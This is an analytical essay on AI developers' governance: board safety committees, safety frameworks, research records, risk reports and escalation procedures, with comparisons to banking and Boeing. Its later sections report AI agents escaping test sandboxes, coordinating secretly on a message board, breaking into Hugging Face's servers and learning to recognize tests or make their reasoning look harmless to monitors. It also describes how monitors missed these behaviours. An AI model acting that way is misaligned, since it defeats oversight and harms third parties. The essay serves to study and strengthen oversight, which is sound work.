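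The ownership terms also create pressure against delay. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that two-thirds of shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's board in any 12 months. A director who annoys investors by insisting on delays therefore runs some risk of removal, although the nonprofit's large shareholding makes such a vote harder to win. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group worries that this could bias the committee, which serves the nonprofit, towards speed.

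The most important question is what the committee knew before July. OpenAI staff noticed in May that agents were communicating on an improvised message board, and nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about it. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack. This is a sensible job for it, but the investigation should also cover the committee's own role before the attack. The problem is the flow of information if nobody told the committee, but if it knew and did nothing, the problem is its judgement, and more reports would not have helped.

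### The second independent director and the annual report

The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who served only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks early, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also joined the committee, and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote in them.

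*OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, and two directors out of 11 cannot win a vote on their own. Christiano's appointment probably still helps more than his one vote would, because it gives the committee a second member who can follow the technical evidence. He is also unlikely to reassure people for the sake of it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

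OpenAI had published little that anyone could use to judge the committee. The agreement requires the company to report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year. In September, Not For Private Gain found that no report had appeared and expected the first one soon, since the restructuring had taken place in late October 2025. The agreement sets no precise date and doesn't require the report to mention the committee, so a report only about medical grants and helpful products could satisfy the wording. The group wants the report to cover when the committee used its powers, how it learned of incidents, what staff it has, and whether its contractual rights would survive a stock market listing.

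A law could require companies to disclose much of this while letting them keep technical details secret. For each model, a company could state the date the committee first saw the test results, what further evidence the committee requested and whether it delayed the release. Outsiders could then see how long directors had to review the results before release.

### Anthropic's trust and other developers

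Christiano had earlier been one of the first members of a different oversight body, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In September 2023, Anthropic described the trust as having five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees elect some of the company's directors but leave individual decisions to others. Anthropic planned for the share of directors they elect to grow to a majority.

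Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot block a release by itself. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the board or replace directors they had chosen, and the model could launch before they succeeded. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to tell the board and the trust before acting on a decision to go ahead. The trustees could then object, but they had no veto like the one OpenAI's safety committee has.

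Anthropic's trust is more independent because its members do not have to supervise a board on which they also sit, but it is less secure. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as those powers grow. OpenAI, by contrast, cannot end its agreement with California without the attorney general's consent. A developer could combine the two designs by letting outsiders choose most of the directors and giving a committee of those directors the power to stop a release.

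Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to much larger companies, whose boards also oversee advertising, competition cases and many other matters. Google DeepMind's safety councils consist of its own senior staff, so they are closer to management than to a board. The EU Code of Practice, which Google has signed, requires an oversight body but does not explicitly give it the power that OpenAI's committee has to halt a model that meets the company's thresholds.

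### When the law forced banks to appoint risk committees

The effect of legally requiring such committees on risk is easier to study in banking. After the financial crisis, rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The banks with powerful risk officers in Ellul and Yerramilli's study had mostly chosen to have them, while the new rules forced such arrangements on banks that had not.

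In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel, Joseph Haubrich and Lalitha Naveen studied a legal requirement for banks above certain sizes to have a risk committee or a risk officer. They first compared banks that had to create a committee or appoint an officer with banks that already had one. If risk fell equally in both groups, the mandate would not explain the fall. They then compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. A bank with $10.5 billion in assets should be much like one with $9.5 billion, apart from its legal duties. They found that neither the committee nor the officer had a causal effect on a bank's risk.

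This is the closest thing to an experiment on compulsory board oversight, and the result is discouraging but not conclusive. Few banks are close to $50 billion in size, so a modest benefit could be hard to detect. Other rules, including a cap on debit card fees, also start at $10 billion and might have changed banks' behaviour in ways that hid an effect. Some of the banks that still had no committee in 2010 may have had businesses so simple that a committee had little to do. Government examiners also supervised American banks before the law, so a committee may have added less than it would at an AI company with no comparable supervisor.

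A bank can create a risk committee without giving it influence. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, had a board risk committee but went without a chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, although it was supposed to have one. It collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that the board had not received adequate information about the bank's risks and had not held managers accountable for them.

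An AI company's committee would have a further disadvantage because it could not ask for loss estimates like a bank's. Merely requiring a committee to exist would therefore probably achieve little. OpenAI's agreement covers more promising details, such as the power to stop a release and the chair's independence, but the banking study did not test these separately.

### Boeing's safety committee and the missing bolts

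Boeing is a useful comparison because its directors set up a dedicated safety committee after two fatal crashes, and another serious failure followed. The crashes, of 737 MAX aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors under the Delaware duty of oversight. In 2021 a judge let the case proceed on allegations that, before the crashes, no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and the board had not discussed the subject regularly. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

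By then Boeing had changed its board, adding a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019. The committee, chaired by a retired admiral, oversees the safety of Boeing's aircraft from design to operation. The company also set up a safety organization and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to business managers. On paper, these changes dealt with many of the weaknesses described in the lawsuit.

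On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, with eight people slightly injured. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back, and nobody had recorded the removal. In June 2025 the investigators concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers in removing parts. They also faulted the Federal Aviation Administration's supervision.

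One accident does not prove that the committee was useless, since it may have prevented other failures and directors could not be expected to check bolts themselves. The missing record is more relevant. Boeing had a procedure for documenting removed parts, but workers did not follow it consistently. Directors who asked only whether the procedure existed would have been reassured without learning about this problem.

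After the crashes, Congress ordered a separate panel of experts to study Boeing's safety culture. The panel began its work before the accident and reported in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. A board committee hears mostly from senior managers. If those managers have a more favorable view of safety than factory workers do, the committee will not correct for that by meeting with them often.

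Managers at an AI company could tell directors that every agent has a monitor, while engineers know that some evaluations run without one. A law that requires a board committee should therefore let its members question engineers without managers present, and give the committee staff or internal auditors who can check a sample of runs. Directors could then compare what managers tell them with the records of a particular test, including who approved it and whether the monitor was on.

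## Written plans, alignment research records and risk reports

Directors can check what managers tell them against a test record only if somebody kept one. At Boeing's factory, nobody recorded removing the panel, so nobody could have noticed from the paperwork that its bolts were missing. AI companies write a great deal, but a law has to specify which documents it requires, and written plans, alignment research records and risk reports are quite different kinds.

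A plan for managing risk sets out what could go wrong, what the company will do about it and who decides. The safety frameworks that developers publish are plans. An alignment research record covers individual experiments: the question, the method, what failed, and what the company decided as a result. A risk report gives the company's view of how dangerous its models are on a certain date, with the reasons. Here is how a company might deal with hacking tests in each document (the entries are invented):

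- Plan, January: "No model takes a hacking test with internet access unless a live monitor is running and the head of safety has agreed."
- Research record, April: "The monitor missed 9 of 20 staged break-outs in which the model wrote no reasoning. We are keeping internet access off until a new version catches at least 19."
- Risk report, July: "We rate the risk from hacking tests as low because the test network is isolated. The monitor alone would not justify this rating."

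Someone who read only the plan would think that a live monitor made internet access safe. The April entry shows that it doesn't, and the July report shows whether managers took the entry into account. Current rules mainly cover plans and risk reports, and none clearly requires a company to record failed alignment research.

### How writing can change a decision

Anyone who writes down why a risk is low has to find the reasons. A manager can say in a meeting that the monitor would catch a misbehaving agent, and nobody may ask for evidence. Someone who has to include the monitor's catch rate in a report must ask for the figure, and may learn that nobody has measured it.

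Preparing documents for an outsider can uncover even more. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company had found these cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company had held the evidence of this break-in for about seven months but looked at it only when it had to hand it over. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the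 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

A written plan can also commit a company before it knows what it will have to give up to keep the commitment. In January, for example, nobody knows which model will be late or what a competitor will release in June. If managers promise in January to stop at a certain danger sign, they can continue past it in June only by breaking a written promise that staff, directors or a regulator can point to.

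However, the company can rewrite the promise. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized Anthropic because the third version of its safety policy, from February 2026, dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei has a point, since a policy written for older models may fit new ones badly. But a company is most likely to want flexibility when a promise becomes hard to keep, which is when the promise was meant to constrain it. A law could let companies weaken a rule only for models whose training starts after they announce the change. Managers could then correct a bad rule but couldn't use the change to release a model they had already started training.

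### Twelve safety frameworks, scored

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has made the most detailed comparison of such plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI gave more weight to the criteria it thought more important, and firm promises scored higher than vague ones.

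Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best existing text on every criterion. It was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
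| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

The gap between 75% for governance and 39% for analysis fits the case for organizational requirements rather well. Between them, the twelve companies have written down most of what SaferAI looks for in governance. No company has even half of it, but each could copy the missing parts from the others this year. No company has written a good method for working out how large the risks are. SaferAI's researchers suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, while risk analysis may need practices still being developed.

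The frameworks are weakest where they bear most directly on misalignment. The researchers found the measures against loss of control, meaning a model escaping its developer's authority, "vastly underdeveloped", and most companies described open research questions instead of safeguards. Every company scored under 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. No company scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of danger it had not already thought of.

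SaferAI scored what companies wrote in their frameworks, not whether they followed them. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its model Grok 4 without the usual document containing them. The researchers also scored whether a process existed rather than how good it was, so a company could earn points for a danger threshold set far too high. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, which covers more than the framework, gave them 20% and 5%. The researchers disclose a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

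The scores also cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which predates the rewrite that Calvin criticized. SaferAI found that several companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification. Without a list of changes, an outsider has to compare two long documents line by line to find out whether a company has dropped a promise. Requiring companies to list their changes and give reasons would add very little work.

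### What a research record should contain

A research record lets someone outside the team find out what the company tried, what it learned and whether the result affected anything. The table shows two invented entries for the same experiment.

| Part of the entry | Useful entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does training our coding agent on ethical advice make it take fewer unauthorized actions? | Alignment of coding agents |
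| Expectation, written beforehand | The rate will at least halve, including in runs where the agent does not suspect a test. If not, its restrictions stay. | None |
| Method | 2,000 simulated jobs before the training and 2,000 after it, with the same tasks. Transcripts stored. | Standard evaluations |
| Result | Runs with unauthorized actions fell from 120 to 50. Among the 500 runs in each set with no sign that the agent suspected a test, they fell from 30 to 25. | Significant improvement |
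| Failures | Two earlier versions of the training had no effect. A third made the agent refuse ordinary work. | None |
| Doubts | The agent may mostly have learned to recognize tests. One reviewer disagrees, and her note is attached. | More research would be valuable |
| Decision | On 3 March the head of safety kept the restrictions in place and ordered a new test by 1 May. | Results shared with the team |

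The useful entry shows why lifting the agent's restrictions would be a mistake. Nearly all of the 58% fall in unauthorized actions came from runs in which the agent seemed to suspect a test, and the fall from 30 to 25 in the other runs could easily be chance. The empty entry is true, but a product manager who read "significant improvement" might reasonably ask to lift the restrictions. The recorded expectation also matters, because it keeps the team from deciding afterwards that the average was what it had wanted to know.

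Failures belong in the record partly because other people would otherwise repeat them. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on refusals barely helped, which is useful to anyone planning to try it. Records of failures also help readers judge how strong the evidence from a success is. If a company tries 20 methods that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of passing a certain test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A risk report that mentions only the method that passed will look convincing unless readers can also see the records of the other 19.

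Some evidence from medicine suggests that recording plans in advance affects the results researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register trials publicly in advance. Ordinary care had also improved, which left new treatments less room to help. But registration probably explains part of the fall, because researchers who must name their main measure in advance can no longer pick a flattering one at the end.

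The duty to keep research records could backfire if plaintiffs can demand those records after an accident. A company's lawyers may then tell engineers to discuss doubts by telephone and write only uninformative entries. Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring the use of official accident reports in lawsuits for damages. An AI law could similarly protect doubts that staff record honestly, while leaving companies fully liable for hiding or falsifying entries. The drawback is that some people harmed by a model would find it harder to win their lawsuits.

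Secrecy is easier to handle because the record doesn't have to be public. A regulator or auditor could pick ten decisions from the past year and ask to see the entries supporting them. If the company relaxed an agent's restrictions in March and the only relevant entry dates from May, somebody probably wrote it to justify the decision after the fact.

### What outsiders found in Anthropic's risk reports

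Anthropic has let METR review several of its risk reports, so outsiders know more about how reliable these documents are than they do for most developers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the 186-page report from August 2026 covers the company's public models and two unreleased ones, and that staff were already using the more capable of the two, Model 2, heavily. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, and attributed the change to the break-ins during hacking tests.

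In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) the argument for that rating consists of numbered claims. The main ones are roughly these:

- The models are unlikely to be capable of much serious harm without anyone noticing.
- The misalignment that the company knows about is unlikely to do much damage.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that the company has missed, is very unlikely.
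- Monitoring and other controls would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believes. This layout makes the report easier to criticize, since a critic can accept some claims and reject others.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

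Agreement on those terms should worry a regulator more than the word "low" suggests. If a model is safe because of how the company trained it, there is some hope that similar training will work on its successor. But the argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough weakens with every improvement, and Model 2 was already noticeably better than Mythos 5 at much of the company's internal work.

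METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it removed nothing and they didn't change any conclusions.

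Earlier reviewers had also thought that conclusions were probably right but the evidence for them was too weak. In May METR (2026) examined the February report's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the claim because of what people had learned about the model since its release, including from METR's own tests, but it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. In March METR (2026) had reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and had warned that the model's ability to notice when it was being tested could weaken the results.

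### The understated speed-up

METR's most serious criticism concerned the pace of Anthropic's research. The company uses its models to help develop their successors, which shortens the time people have to find a fault in one model before it affects the next. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a warning threshold. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

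In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

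Anthropic's public sentence was defensible if the factor was 1.97. But a reader would have taken it to mean that the company still had some distance to go, and the private report shows that its own staff were unsure of that.

Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. This estimate is very uncertain, and Brinsa reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Staff polls were even less useful. Employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same computers to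 run them.

When the evidence allows any value from 1.1 to 2.9, a company that must report only whether it is above or below 2 can honestly choose the more convenient answer. A law could require companies to report the range, the central estimate and the strongest evidence against their conclusion, with the public and private versions agreeing on all three. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded the day after its publication that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, less than three months after the August report, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

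Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove details that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and perhaps even a safety concern, but readers have to trust METR, and METR has to rely on records the company chose to share. This is one of the better arguments for a public inspector who is entitled to see everything but forbidden to pass on trade secrets.

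### Why flawed reports were still worth having

All the criticism above was possible because Anthropic had written down its reasons. If a company publishes only one sentence calling its risk low, METR has nothing to recalculate. This gives developers a reason to explain less, because the one that explains itself most fully will receive the most criticism. A law requiring a certain amount of detail from every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

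The August report also disclosed mistakes that were embarrassing for Anthropic, several of which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company had run agents without monitoring or restrictions although they had access to sensitive resources. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had also let grading in training influence the reasoning that models write, which can teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless and so make monitors less useful. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights a gap in a classifier (an automatic filter for dangerous content) that the company had failed to notice for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic revised its earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons for the worse.

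The reviews also seem to have affected how the company behaves. After the May review, METR expected Anthropic to correct the published February report. The October review relied on a single document, while for the November assessment Anthropic provided internal training data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers over some 11 weeks. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also given advice on tracking incidents. Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August, which suggests that it had not solved that problem.

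It is harder to show that any of these documents stopped or delayed something dangerous. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" while staff were using Model 2 heavily, and there is no public sign that they used it less afterwards. Perhaps no change was needed because "low" was still acceptable. To check this, a regulator could ask the company to state, beside each rating, what it would do differently if the rating were one step higher.

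### Evidence from pollution and workplace injuries

Nobody has yet measured whether compulsory plans or reports make AI safer. Researchers have studied compulsory planning in other industries, where they can count the harm.

Around 1990, American states began to require factories that used toxic chemicals to study their own processes and write a plan for reducing pollution, though the factories generally didn't have to carry it out. Only 14 states adopted such laws, so Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, could compare changes at plants in those states with changes at plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by nearly 30% more, and were more likely to report measures to reduce pollution at its source. The difference disappeared about six years after a state passed its law.

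This is a large effect for a rule that mostly required paperwork. However, the plants reported their own releases to a federal register, and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount. A plant whose use fell just below that limit would appear to have stopped releasing the chemical altogether. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that this reporting limit could account for as much as 40% of the fall in reported releases there. States that chose to pass planning laws may also have been pressuring polluters in other ways.

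The effect may have faded for several reasons. Plants may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out of them. Plants in other states may have caught up as the same ideas spread. Or planning may have become a routine in which someone changed the date on last year's document, as Coglianese warned. Bennear's data can't show which of these happened, but a legislature should probably not expect the first few years of a planning rule to be typical.

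A California rule on workplace injuries shows more clearly where the benefit comes from. Since 1991, nearly every employer in the state has had to have a written injury prevention programme and carry it out by finding and correcting hazards, investigating accidents and training workers. In *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012), a study for the RAND Corporation, John Mendeloff and colleagues tracked injury rates at businesses that state inspectors had visited.

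Inspectors found a violation of the rule in about a quarter of inspections. In four out of five of these cases, they cited the employer only for having no written programme, and the average fine was about $150. Injuries did not fall afterwards at those businesses. In the remaining cases, about 5% of all inspections, the inspector looked further and found that the employer was failing to train workers, correct hazards or investigate accidents. Injury rates at those businesses fell by more than 20% over the next two years.

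Both groups had been inspected and cited, so the visit alone doesn't explain the difference. But inspectors did not choose at random where to look further. They may have chosen businesses that had just had an unusually bad year, which tend to improve anyway. The inspectors who asked harder questions may also have been better at getting other hazards fixed. Even so, the contrast is hard to dismiss. Mendeloff and colleagues thought that the rule as a whole had a real effect, but a modest one, largely because inspectors often checked only the document.

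### Whether AI developers have fixes to find

The factories and employers in these studies mostly had known remedies available. A plant manager who found where a solvent was escaping could repair a valve or buy a different solvent. An employer who investigated why workers kept cutting their hands could put a guard on the saw. The law made them investigate, and the fixes they found were often cheap and sometimes saved money.

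Like leaking valves, some hazards at AI companies have known fixes. The four break-ins by Claude models came from a misconfigured network, and an engineer can check before each test whether a machine can reach the internet. Testing the classifier daily with a forbidden request would probably have exposed its gap within days instead of eleven months. The company already had the monitor that the unmonitored agents needed. A planning duty could plausibly reduce such mistakes as much as it reduced valve leaks, and they caused much of the trouble in the 2026 incidents.

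The evidence from factories applies very little to a model that pursues its own aims and hides them, since nobody knows of a remedy for that. A plan can still specify what the company will do without one, such as keeping the model away from its own training systems until two independent tests agree. SaferAI found that companies list research questions under this heading, which suggests that few have written such a plan.

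The fading that Bennear found might also work differently for AI developers. A chemical plant can run the same process for twenty years, so it has fewer cheap improvements left to make over time. A frontier developer produces a new model every few months, often with new abilities and more access, so it will have new faults to find each time. The greater concern is that known remedies will fix a smaller share of these faults as models get better at evading monitors.

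Mendeloff and colleagues suggested that inspectors start from an injury or a hazard and ask why the employer's programme had not prevented it. The same method would suit inspections of AI developers, since the inspector wouldn't have to judge a whole safety framework in the abstract. For the break-in of January 2026, an inspector would ask who was supposed to check that the test network was closed, when they last did so, and why seven months passed before anyone read the transcript.

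## Escalation: getting a warning to someone who can stop the work

At Anthropic, nobody could raise the alarm about the January break-in until somebody read the transcript. OpenAI's problem in the summer of 2026 was instead escalation. Its staff noticed signs of trouble three times before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but each time the work continued or soon resumed.

### From an alarm to a restart

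The table shows a simple escalation procedure for a company that tests AI agents on closed networks. The rules are invented.

| Step | Rule | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff report any agent that reaches the internet or contacts another agent without permission | An engineer sees something odd that is not on the list |
| First responder | The security engineer on call examines the report | The engineer can recognize a human intruder but not a misaligned model |
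| Deadline | The engineer decides within 30 minutes whether the alarm is false | The engineer decides to "keep an eye on it", and the deadline passes |
| Who must hear of it | The head of safety, on the same day | The message describes a server fault and leaves out what the agents did |
| Who may stop the work | The engineer on call or the head of safety, without asking the research team | The engineer has the power but is afraid of ruining a colleague's experiment |
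| Who may restart it | Only the head of safety, in writing, once staff understand the cause | The team repairs the server and carries on |

A trigger works best if staff can check a log to see whether it has occurred. OpenAI's policy used a vaguer trigger, committing the company to pause development of a model that reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that the models behind the July attack might have reached that level. In August OpenAI applied the "critical" label to a different model, Astra. It is much easier to establish whether an agent on a closed network has reached the internet than to agree on how capable a model is, which experts can argue about for weeks.

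The power to stop a model is also less useful if nobody knows everywhere it is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models behind the attack. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

The decision to restart gets less attention than the decision to stop. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that had got around its sandbox, and had restored access weeks later with new monitoring. In a test on a small set of past jobs in which the model had misbehaved, the monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the company had no real formal standard for this decision. The test was sensible, but it covered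 only known failures. Managers who choose the standard after seeing the results can choose one that the model already meets. A company could avoid this by writing down the conditions for a restart on the day it stops the work.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what staff noticed before and after the attack. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and use a security flaw in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards in its customers' versions. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

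| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | The work continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using a message board during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
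| 4–5 July | A service that the agents relied on failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | They opened a security incident, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Nobody noticed that agents had rebuilt the board, reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broken into Hugging Face | Nothing |
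| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking their own agents to the attack | They told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

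### Where the warnings stopped

OpenAI has not said whom the team told in May. By 27 June, at least some responders also knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know that it existed or what it meant. No step in the process brought the information to the people deciding whether to restart.

The advice of 27 June is easier to understand given that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. A responder who sees one probing a network may think that the test is working, and needs to ask whether the agent is probing its assigned target or the company's own systems. The company can write that distinction into a rule in advance, so that the engineer on call doesn't have to work it out alone. The procedure also has to work when the experts are asleep. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends,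 the last at about five in the morning in San Francisco, though nothing suggests that the timing changed the decisions.

On 5 July the responders treated the problem as a security breach. They blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, revoked exposed credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI then restarted tests with agents that still had the same tendencies, and within about a day the agents had found another way out. The responders' steps would have made sense against a human intruder, who might have moved on.

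OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits much of this, listing "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" among the causes. It adds that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have".

The person on call was not mainly to blame. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that aviation investigators use to sort the causes of an accident into four levels, from the mistakes of the people directly involved up to the influence of the organization. The advice to let the test continue belongs at the lowest level. Replacing the person on call would not have fixed the higher-level causes, which were the missing link between the May team and the security staff and the decision to run dangerous tests without the monitors that OpenAI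 used elsewhere.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a review of these decisions. Wijk and colleagues investigated how the agents behaved, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they noted. The public account of the failure to escalate therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

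### OpenAI's new protocol

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which predates the attack, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for deciding whether an event counts as an incident, rating its severity and notifying the right teams. Employees could escalate concerns under it. But the framework says only that the company will escalate potential incidents "as appropriate", and it mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It is unclear how far the plan applied to a research prototype whose agents were leaving notes for one another.

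The new protocol adds detail to this plan in four areas:

- It will list kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate and a response for each level of severity. The examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents.
- It will cover warnings from employees as well as from automated monitors.
- It will name the teams that must take part in the response, including safety and security staff.
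- It will settle who may pause or end the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders who are affected, and approve a restart.

Much of this was still a plan when OpenAI published it in August. The company said it was "developing" the severity levels, and the outline doesn't specify how serious an incident must be before the board's safety committee hears of it.

The most concrete rule is OpenAI's 30-minute deadline. Its monitors now page security and research staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The new rule requires them to have enough evidence to continue, whereas the responders on 27 June seem to have asked whether they had enough reason to stop. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

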